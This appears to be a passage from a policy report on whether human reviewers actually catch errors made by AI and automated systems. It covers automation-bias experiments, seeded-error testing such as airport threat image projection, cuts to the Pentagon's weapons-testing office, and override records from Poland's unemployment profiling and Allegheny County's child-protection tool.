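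Complacency and the prevalence effect both get worse as a system improves, because errors become rarer and checking seems less worthwhile. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that current AI often fails by producing something plausible but false. They also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

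A more accurate program can make the public much safer even if its reviewer becomes much worse at catching mistakes. Suppose a program makes 50 mistakes in every 1,000 recommendations and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of them, so ten get through. The supplier then improves the program until it makes only two mistakes per 1,000. The reviewer, who now hardly ever sees a mistake, catches only 30 per cent of them, but on average between one and two get through.

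If an unusual storm or a new type of decoy pushes the program back to 50 mistakes per 1,000, a reviewer who still catches only 30 per cent lets 35 through, more than three times as many as at the start. The reviewer might notice the change and become more careful, but that takes time, and an agency that had relaxed its other safeguards because a human was checking would have few other ways to stop the mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the argument depends only on the catch rate falling as errors become rare.

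### Controllers with an imperfect conflict detector

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers who handled simulated traffic with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked reliably, they performed better and reported a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

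The controllers depended on the aid despite their professional skill. The result concerns one conflict and cannot show how often a real aid would fail or whether its everyday benefits would outweigh the failures. The experiment also simulated "Free Flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots share responsibility for decisions that controllers now make. Controllers who issue every instruction themselves might be more aware of the traffic.

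The experiment is most relevant to tools that point out conflicts minutes or seconds ahead. SMART works hours ahead, and a specialist or a traffic manager checks its advice. None of the experiments described here tested people in those jobs.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The largest experiment on military decisions, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with the image partly hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. Once they had answered each round, they usually received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

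Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, reasoning that a little knowledge breeds overconfidence. As they expected, people with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after the algorithm's advice, with a 25 per cent chance of doing so, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least and 16 per cent for those with the most. Doing well in practice also made people more independent. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

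Switching doesn't by itself show automation bias, though, because the advice was right half the time. The task was also very hard. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, and guessing would have produced 2.5. It's reasonable for someone who is more or less guessing to take advice from a system that has supposedly had "extensive testing and training."

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer.

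| | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Wrong AI advice followed (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes towards it. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference.

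Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the result, but they acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove this. It did not randomly assign people to attend West Point, and the surveys took place three years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. Background in AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for the other differences, which makes AI training a less likely cause.

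The figures for wrong advice probably understate its effect in both groups. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, but the percentages seem to include people who were wrong from the start. The finding that participants in both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials has a similar problem. Only half the advice was correct, so they would have had to reject nearly all the correct advice to reach that figure. The figure makes more sense if it includes people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. In that case, it is poor evidence that either group distrusted the algorithm.

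This experiment differs most from a command post in its error rate. A cadet who received wrong advice in five of ten rounds had little opportunity to become complacent. An officer who has seen a targeting system get several hundred recommendations right has had more opportunity, but neither survey tested that situation.

### The missing experiment on patent examiners

No published experiment appears to have measured whether patent examiners notice an AI search tool's mistakes. The closest study, *Machine learning and human capital complementarities* (Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal, 2020), tested patent searches by graduate students rather than examiners. The machine-learning tool favoured earlier documents whose wording resembled the application's, and people needed expertise in the field to find the most relevant ones. Applicants choose the wording of their applications, so unusual wording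 could cause the tool to miss the most relevant document.

The findings of the other experiments apply only partly to examiners. An examiner who misses a document makes an error of omission, as the students did when they missed an event that their aid failed to announce. But the students could have seen the event on a gauge, whereas the examiner has to search for a document that isn't on the screen. Examiners also work actively on each case and have hours for it, which should help. How far these differences offset each other is unknown.

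### Officials, lenders and doctors

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments on public administration in the Netherlands. The first, with 605 participants, found no evidence that people were more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than an equivalent one from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this. It also found that people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from software or an expert, which the paper calls selective adherence.

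The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither pattern. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm when investigating childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert, though nobody knows how long such an effect would last.

This test of automation bias checks only whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. People who defer equally to both show no automation bias by this measure, but they could still approve many mistakes. Equal deference is therefore weak evidence that an agency's reviewers will catch errors.

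In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) tested more directly whether people catch errors. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow the advice of either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

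Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong gauge reading, which is visible in a single case. It is a pattern across many cases, and each biased recommendation may look defensible by itself. An agency would do better to check its statistics for discrimination than to expect individual reviewers to notice it.

Doctors using language models have made similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and access to advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

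The trial was small and used GPT-4o, which is well behind current models. Newer models should make fewer such errors. For the reasons above, that might make each remaining error harder for a doctor to catch, but the trial did not test this.

### When a human makes the result worse

A person who checks an AI system can reject good advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but slightly worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were mainly in decision tasks.

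People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to lower accuracy when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so cases where adding a person lowers accuracy are probably more common now.

These results are a reason not to expect human review to raise average accuracy, but a weaker reason not to use a person to prevent disasters. A reviewer who wrongly delays ten flights and prevents one collision lowers average accuracy but is well worth employing. Few of these experiments weighted errors by their consequences, which a test of oversight in defence or air traffic control would have to do.

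### Training, warnings and a second pair of eyes

The second experiment in Skitka's NASA report tested several inexpensive remedies on 144 students. Some worked alone and others in pairs. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. In training, the experimenters told some students that they could check the aid, told others that they must, and taught a third group about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

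Only the lesson about errors reduced how often students followed wrong instructions. Students who had it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by those who had the ordinary training. Students who were told to verify but did not have the lesson followed 3.31, too small a difference from ordinary training to distinguish from chance. The "Verify" label and the second person had no effect. No remedy reduced the number of events that students missed because the aid did not flag them.

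These results are relevant to the EU AI Act, which calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness helped with one type of error, but the trained students still followed more than 40 per cent of the wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." Training can evidently reduce it, at least for the length of an experiment, but Skitka's study included no later follow-up to check whether the effect lasted.

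Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's experiment, but the pairs sat at the same screen and shared the same aid. Only one person could press the buttons, and the other had arithmetic problems to solve. Two people who judge a case separately, without seeing each other's answers, might do better. The AI Act requires separate confirmation of this kind for remote biometric identification, and Skitka's experiment does not show that it fails.

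### Accountability, explanations and feedback

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried making professional pilots accountable for how they used automation in simulated flights, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. This may be because feeling responsible makes people careful, or because careful people tend to feel responsible. Either way, a rule that names the responsible commander or controller may not change what that person does.

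The pilots were also likely to remember seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. An overseer who sincerely reports checking something may be wrong, which is a good reason to log what appeared on the screen.

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) summarises an online experiment by Walter, Biermann and Horton in which participants took advice from a biased algorithm. A simple explanation of how the algorithm worked helped more participants recognise the bias, but it did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both their recognition of the bias and their decisions.

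Walter argues that feedback works best when the task and the algorithm stay the same and somebody can find out which decisions were right. Air traffic controllers usually get feedback within minutes, but military commanders may never learn who was in a targeted building. Patent examiners could get some if the office checked a sample of their searches and told them what they had missed, though this would mean searching those applications twice.

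### Forced pauses and judging first

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Searchers improved only when the researchers inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. Those searchers also raised more false alarms. A radiologist who did the same would recall more healthy patients, and an air-defence crew could fire at something harmless. Airport security uses a related method, projecting fictional threats into X-ray images of real bags.

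A pause may be more useful when people have a recommendation to resist. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people make decisions about food with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it to appear, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing people an explanation did. However, participants disliked the designs that worked best, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

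People who judge a case before seeing the software's advice can still be misled by it. Every participant in the aircraft experiments answered before the advice arrived, and members of the public still abandoned correct answers for wrong ones. Judging first also takes time. An examiner who searched for an hour before opening the software's ranked list would use one of the 20 hours available for the whole application. An officer with less than two and a half minutes for each target would have to assess the target independently and then compare the result with the software's, which would lose much of the speed the military bought the software to gain.

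## Tests of human oversight before approval and during service

Experiments on students, cadets and doctors show how people tend to behave when they check a machine, but not whether an agency's own staff catch the errors of the system they use. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation regulators that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." It suggested asking applicants whether the role they expect a person to play is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Answering that question requires testing the person and the system together, and most testing is narrower.

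### The software, the interface and the person

One version of the hypothetical attack drone draws a box around each vehicle it recognises and waits for a soldier to tap one. Testers can run the recognition software on thousands of labelled pictures, without a soldier present, and count how many tractors it mistakes for armoured vehicles. They can test the interface by checking whether soldiers can read the drone's status and find the cancel button in time. Neither test shows whether a soldier will refuse to tap a box drawn around a tractor. To find out, testers have to let soldiers fly realistic missions in which some of the boxes are wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they tap.

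The other two results are not enough to calculate the third. Suppose the software mistakes 5 per cent of tractors for armour, and soldiers looking at the same pictures without boxes also mistake 5 per cent. If the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, the software and the soldiers would both mistake only one tractor in 400. But a blurred picture can mislead the soldier as well as the software, and a soldier who sees a box may look less carefully. If the soldiers accept everything the software highlights, one tractor in 20 is mistaken for armour, the same rate as with the software alone.

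The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, covers all three kinds of test. Testers must assess usability and try the AI model on data that its developers have never seen, including unfamiliar examples. They must also evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, even outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. The last requirement comes close to a test of effective oversight, although the manual sets no minimum rate of errors that users must catch. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover the language models that the military already uses.

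### Simulation with working controllers

In air traffic control, the usual way to test people and software together is a real-time simulation. Working controllers sit at realistic consoles and handle simulated traffic that moves at normal speed, while other people play the pilots and answer on the radio. Each controller typically handles comparable traffic with and without the new tool, and the testers change the call signs so that nobody recognises the scenario.

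Researchers count how often two aircraft come too close in simulation, but qualified controllers rarely let that happen, so a few days of trials may produce no cases. Researchers therefore also record how long a controller takes to act once a conflict becomes visible, how many instructions each aircraft needs, and how much time the controller spends on the radio. They ask controllers to rate their workload every few minutes. Some freeze the screen without warning and ask where the aircraft were, to test whether the controller is still keeping track of the traffic.

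A test of oversight should also include failures. The experimenters can silence the conflict alert for one pair of aircraft, raise a false alarm for another, freeze the radar data or have a pilot climb to the wrong level. Metzger and Parasuraman ran a small test of this kind with an inaccurate conflict detector, and they would have seen only the detector's benefits if it had always worked.

Testing SMART, the FAA's planning tool, would require a longer simulation with more people. The experimenters could put an incorrect storm forecast in the morning's data, have the specialists and a facility's manager respond to the resulting recommendation, and then give the afternoon's traffic to a controller. They would record who noticed the error, if anyone did, and how much time was left. This simulation could supply some of the test results that House members requested from the FAA in October.

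### What EASA asks for

The 2024 edition of EASA's guidance on machine learning groups human-factors evidence under headings that include explanations during operation, teamwork between people and AI, interface style, and the management of errors and failures. A proposed new edition, opened for ten weeks of comment in June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to the most autonomous of EASA's AI levels. The specifications EASA proposed in November 2025 are meant to turn this approach into rules.

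In its 2026 conference paper, EASA says a regulator should expect the applicant to define the tasks the system supports, the decisions it may influence and its prohibited uses. Validation should cover abnormal and borderline conditions. The human's role should be "clear and workable," with training, alerts, a means of override and a way to recover. After approval, someone has to monitor for falling performance and misuse. The paper gives no numerical standard for the human's part, so an applicant and a regulator would have to agree on one.

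EASA suggests that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. This is reasonable, because a thorough check protects against errors whatever their source. But it also gives organisations a reason to claim that a person checks everything, since that could spare them the cost of qualifying the software. If the checking is nominal, neither the software nor the person has been shown to work. A regulator could prevent this by requiring organisations to measure what share of errors their checkers catch before it accepts human verification as a substitute for qualification.

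### Project Bluebird's examination

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Project Bluebird, the British research programme on AI controllers, tested its software with an adapted version of the basic course that the air traffic provider NATS gives its trainees. The course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional airspace called Medway. The software could practise on the training exercises, but the researchers held back the final assessments, as the college does with its students.

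Each assessment consisted of three half-hour runs. An instructor watched and graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and a certified assessor then decided whether each was satisfactory. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors, which trainees must also pass. They tested Hawk, a program that follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon, which uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient routes.

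| Program and test date | Judged satisfactory | Judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Both programs failed because a trainee has to be satisfactory in everything. Neither let two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance, but both failed on safety. NATS teaches controllers to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. For example, if one aircraft has to climb through another's path, the controller first stops the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. The assessor found that Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and failed to ensure separation six times, errors that an agency counting only losses of separation would have missed.

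The researchers also checked the examination itself. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by software. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers call this agreement strong, though moderate seems fairer. The instructors were at least as consistent when grading software as when grading trainees. To validate the simulator, the researchers replayed trainees' recorded instructions and compared the resulting flight paths with those from the college's own simulator. Average errors were about a quarter of a nautical mile or less horizontally and under 40 feet vertically. In the worst of the three exercises, about 8 per cent of aircraft were off by more than half the separation minimum, and the researchers examined those by hand. The comparison shows that one simulator reproduces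 the other well enough to run the same examination, but not that either reproduces real traffic.

Neither program is a learning system, so the results are little evidence of what current AI could do. They also don't directly test human oversight, because the humans in the paper's title are examiners, and nobody was supervising the software and correcting its instructions. But Hawk's seven faults would suit a test of supervision, because experts have already identified them. A controller could watch Hawk run the same exercises, with the power to stop any instruction, and the researchers could count how many of the seven faults the controller caught. The project's simulator would allow this, since according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), qualified controllers can observe, question and intervene in a simulation that an AI agent is running.

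### Testing weapons with their operators

The US military tests a weapon in two broad stages. Developmental testing checks whether the design meets its specifications while engineers can still change it. The Department of Defense issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) for this stage. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) called for representative users in cybersecurity tests too, and listed the help desk among the things a test might include.

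An operational test of the tap-to-attack drone would use soldiers from the kind of unit that will receive it, trained as that unit will be, rather than the manufacturer's best pilots. The testers would put tractors and decoys among the armoured vehicles, jam some of the radio links and run some missions after the soldiers had gone a night without sleep. On a test range, unlike a battlefield, the testers know what every object is, so they can compare each tap with what was there. They can also record how long the soldier looked before tapping. Live trials are expensive, so the manual on AI systems tells testers to combine them with simulation, especially for rare and dangerous conditions.

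Each military service has its own agency to run these tests. Above them in the Pentagon, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviews test plans for programmes on the office's oversight list and reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the weapons work. The Project On Government Oversight recounts that Congress created the office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. CBS News reports that by law no weapon system can go into full production without the office's approval. The office's independence from the services matters because a service that has spent years developing a weapon usually wants it to pass.

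### The cuts to the testing office

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shed what he called redundant and non-essential functions. He estimated that this would save $300 million a year and help deliver weapons faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30.

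*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they were covering more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons had become more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office has recovered a little, with 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, according to GAO. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, although cancellations and mergers account for some of the drop.

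Weapons on the Pentagon's faster acquisition path are the most likely to escape oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on this path in February, even though the office had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand its oversight of them. GAO reported that the office's staff were concerned the services could use the path to avoid operational testing, but it did not establish that any service had done so.

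The office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026, according to an August letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who led the letter, wrote that the law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and they asked Hegseth to restore the reports. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also covers the removal. Without the reports, the public cannot learn whether an operational test measured the operators' judgment at all.

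The services still run their own tests after the cuts, but fewer people can now tell a service that its test was too easy. The manual on AI systems had been in force for less than six months when the order came, and it calls for expertise in human-machine teams that a small office may struggle to keep. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum on military AI, dropped its predecessor's layers of review before deployment but ordered standard methods for testing high-security AI within 120 days. The 2026 defence bill's testing provisions may change the office's position again.

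### How many errors a test needs

A test that contains too few errors proves very little. A soldier who misses one wrong box in five on average would still reject all ten wrong boxes in a trial about 11 per cent of the time.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 5 per cent of errors, an agency must test the reviewer on at least 59 errors, and the reviewer must catch them all. A reviewer who misses exactly 5 per cent has a 0.95 chance of catching any one error, so the chance of catching all 59 is 0.95 to the power 59, or about 0.049. If a reviewer does catch all 59, either the true miss rate is below 5 per cent or something has happened that had less than a one-in-20 chance. With 58 errors the chance is 0.051, which is just too high. If the reviewer misses one error, the test needs 93 errors, with the other 92 caught.

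In a seeded-error test, the agency inserts errors itself, so it knows how many there are and does not have to wait for real ones. If real errors occur once in every 1,000 cases, it would take about 59,000 cases to meet 59 of them, or almost 200 shifts for an officer reviewing 300 targets a shift. A worse problem with relying on real errors is that nobody has a list of them. The ones that the reviewer misses may never come to light, so the agency would be counting mostly the errors that the reviewer caught.

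| Miss rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Errors the reviewer must catch without a miss | Cases needed if real errors occur once in 1,000 | Cases needed if 2.9% contain a seeded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 | about 2,030 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 | about 10,300 |

The calculation assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, that catching one does not affect the chance of catching the next, and that the reviewer behaves normally during the test. The 2.9 per cent seeding rate in the last column comes from an airport, where security staff have tested these assumptions for longer than anyone else.

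### False weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners look at thousands of X-ray images and almost never see a bomb. Threat image projection (TIP) software tests them by inserting a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag as they look at it. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the weapon was inserted. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it; otherwise, somebody searches the bag. The system records whether the screener caught or missed each inserted weapon.

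Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the FAA bringing the technology to American checkpoints to keep screeners diligent and record their responses. Britain regulates its use on cabin baggage, and the contractor QinetiQ has supported the British programme for more than 20 years. In the EU, screeners whose scores fall below a set threshold must have extra training.

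The largest study, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), covers four years at one European airport, during which 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million false weapons. The screeners changed position roughly every 20 minutes, which is sensible because people quickly lose attention when watching for rare events. They knew the system was monitoring them.

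To check whether the scores reflected how well screeners detect real threats, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79 per cent of these items, and those who did better on the false weapons also did better on the real items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test, a difference that would take an average screener from 79 per cent to about 85. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a correlation in one set of data and none in another, so the evidence is now stronger but still rests heavily on one airport.

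Scoring individual screeners takes a lot of data. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already recommended pooling results for this reason. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score affects anyone's job. Reaching that level took 159 false weapons per screener in the first half-year of the study and 324 in the last, when over 80 per cent of screeners had seen fewer than 324. A test with 59 errors can establish that someone who catches them all is good enough, but 59 is too few to rank staff fairly.

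The requirement rose because screeners' scores had risen, and once most screeners catch over 90 per cent of the false weapons, their scores differ too little to distinguish them well. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have memorised the images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year, so a screener could see the same gun many times. The study could not separate the two explanations.

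Some of the images also look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2022) describes weapons that appear to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle above neatly packed clothes. Screeners in that research judged about a third of the images unrealistic. This probably helps explain why Buser and colleagues found higher catch rates for false weapons than in the covert tests. A screener's catch rate for false weapons is therefore not a reliable estimate of their catch rate for real ones.

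The system did not usefully record false alarms either, because screeners stop many bags for legitimate reasons, such as a large bottle of water. A test of oversight that copies this method must also include recommendations known to be correct and count how many the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

The biggest difference from AI oversight is that these screeners did the search themselves instead of checking a machine's advice, because the X-ray machines in the study had no automatic detection of explosives. The study therefore shows that an organisation can seed errors into routine work for years and learn something true about its staff, but it does not show how well people catch the mistakes of software that is usually right.

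### When people expect a test

One objection is that people try harder when they know they are being tested, so the test measures their best behaviour. A controller in a two-day simulation knows that something will go wrong, but does not expect it on an ordinary night shift. Seeding a test with deliberate errors also makes errors more common. Because people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare (the prevalence effect), reviewers could perform better during a seeded test than they would without one.

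The objection is largely correct for tests before approval, but it applies only to passed tests, which show that people can catch the errors but not that they will do so in service. A failed test is still strong evidence against an arrangement, because if alert controllers who expect a failure miss it, tired ones who do not expect it are unlikely to do better. Testers can make the tests more like service by using long sessions, rare failures and days on which nothing goes wrong.

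There is a better reply in routine service. If seeding never stops and the seeded cases look like all the others, expecting a test becomes part of the job, and the extra vigilance is no longer a distortion because it applies equally to real errors. The covert tests support this to some extent, since screeners who did well on the computer's tests also did well when a person tested them with a real knife. But the screeners also knew that covert tests happened, and they still missed about a fifth of the items.

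The reply fails if people can tell seeded cases from real ones, as some screeners can, or if the agency stops the seeding but keeps quoting the old results. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who only ever sees false threats may assume a bag is safe once the system has indicated that it contains no false threat. They therefore recommend continuing the covert tests.

### Seeding errors in the three sectors

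An airport can use false weapons in tests because a false alarm takes only a few seconds to resolve. A false conflict on a live radar screen might lead a controller to turn a real aircraft into the path of another, so tests of separation belong in simulators. Live tests are less risky in flow management, where the FAA could insert a deliberately poor recommendation into SMART's output, see whether the specialists and the local manager accept it, and withdraw it hours before it affects any flight.

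Seeding false nominations into live target lists would produce test results quickly. If 2.9 per cent of nominations were seeded, an officer who reviews 300 a shift would see about nine false ones in each and reach 59 within seven shifts. But if even one false nomination was not withdrawn, an aircraft might bomb a building that somebody had listed only as a test. The military would do better to seed errors into old cases and have officers review those in exercises, at the same pace as real operations.

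The method is safest in patent examination, but also slowest. The office could take an application for which it already knows the decisive earlier document, remove that document from the search tool's ranked list but not from the underlying database, and see whether the examiner finds it. If the examiner misses it, the office still has months to stop the patent. But at 20 hours an application, 59 applications would take one examiner 1,180 hours, more than half a working year. If the office instead gave one application each to 59 examiners chosen at random, it would learn how well the office as a whole catches the software's omissions, but almost nothing about any one examiner.

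## What records of systems in use show about human review

Even an agency that never plants errors in its reviewers' work to test them keeps records of that work. The easiest figure to publish is the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers reject or change. An override rate is very weak evidence that reviewers catch mistakes, though officials can cite any rate above zero as a sign that reviewers are thinking for themselves.

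Suppose a system makes 2,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 12 of the 20 and also rejects 40 good recommendations by mistake, so she overrides 52, or 2.6 per cent. Her colleague also overrides 52, but he picks them at random without reading any. Since only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, he catches about half of one error on average.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (average) |
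|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 40 | 51.5 |
| Errors let through | 8 | 19.5 |

An auditor could tell the two apart by re-examining the 52 cases that each of them rejected. About 23 per cent of her rejections were right, compared with 1 per cent of his. But this audit would not show how many errors she missed. If the system had made 200 mistakes and she had still caught 12, her overrides would look the same, but 188 errors would have got through. To estimate her misses, the auditor would also have to re-check a random sample of the recommendations she accepted. The sample must be large, because in the original example only about one accepted recommendation in 240 is wrong.

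Time per case has a similar weakness. A logged time of four seconds per case would be strong evidence of inadequate review, because nobody can check much in that time, but a reviewer logged at four minutes may not have spent them on the case.

Few agencies keep all of these records, and fewer publish them. The best records come from welfare and child protection, where courts, inquiries and researchers have been able to examine the files.

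### Poland's unemployment profiles

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how frontline staff profiled everyone through a computer-based interview. Some questions sounded open-ended but had fixed answers. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The software put 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

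The third profile had serious consequences. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut large numbers of people out of employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal. This made clerks the main safeguard. They could change the profile that the software assigned, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks did so in fewer than one case in 100.

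The government's own evaluation makes it hard to believe that clerks left the results alone because they thought the software was nearly always right. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44 per cent of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Panoptykon said clerks accepted the results because they had little time, feared trouble with their superiors and regarded the computer's result as objective.

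The official rate may also have missed some disagreement, because a clerk who expected an unsuitable profile could have chosen a different answer from the list during the interview, which would not have counted as an override. It is also impossible to calculate how many errors the clerks missed, because there was no independent measure of which profile a person should have had.

The Polish government scrapped the system by December 2019 after a legal challenge, not because of the clerks' overrides. The country's human rights commissioner had referred it to the constitutional court, mainly because parliament had not set out in law what data the tool could use.

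### Allegheny's faulty scores

Unlike the Polish record, the Allegheny evaluation that Green cites includes a way to tell which recommendations were wrong. In August 2016, Allegheny County gave staff at its child-protection hotline a tool that scored each referral from 1 to 20 for risk. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, it marked the referral for "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

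The software then developed a fault that made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. This amounted to an unplanned seeded-error test on real cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what staff had decided, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

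Staff investigated 66 per cent of all referrals marked mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those the tool had marked by mistake. They were therefore more likely to reject a wrong flag than a correct one, but they still followed most of the wrong flags.

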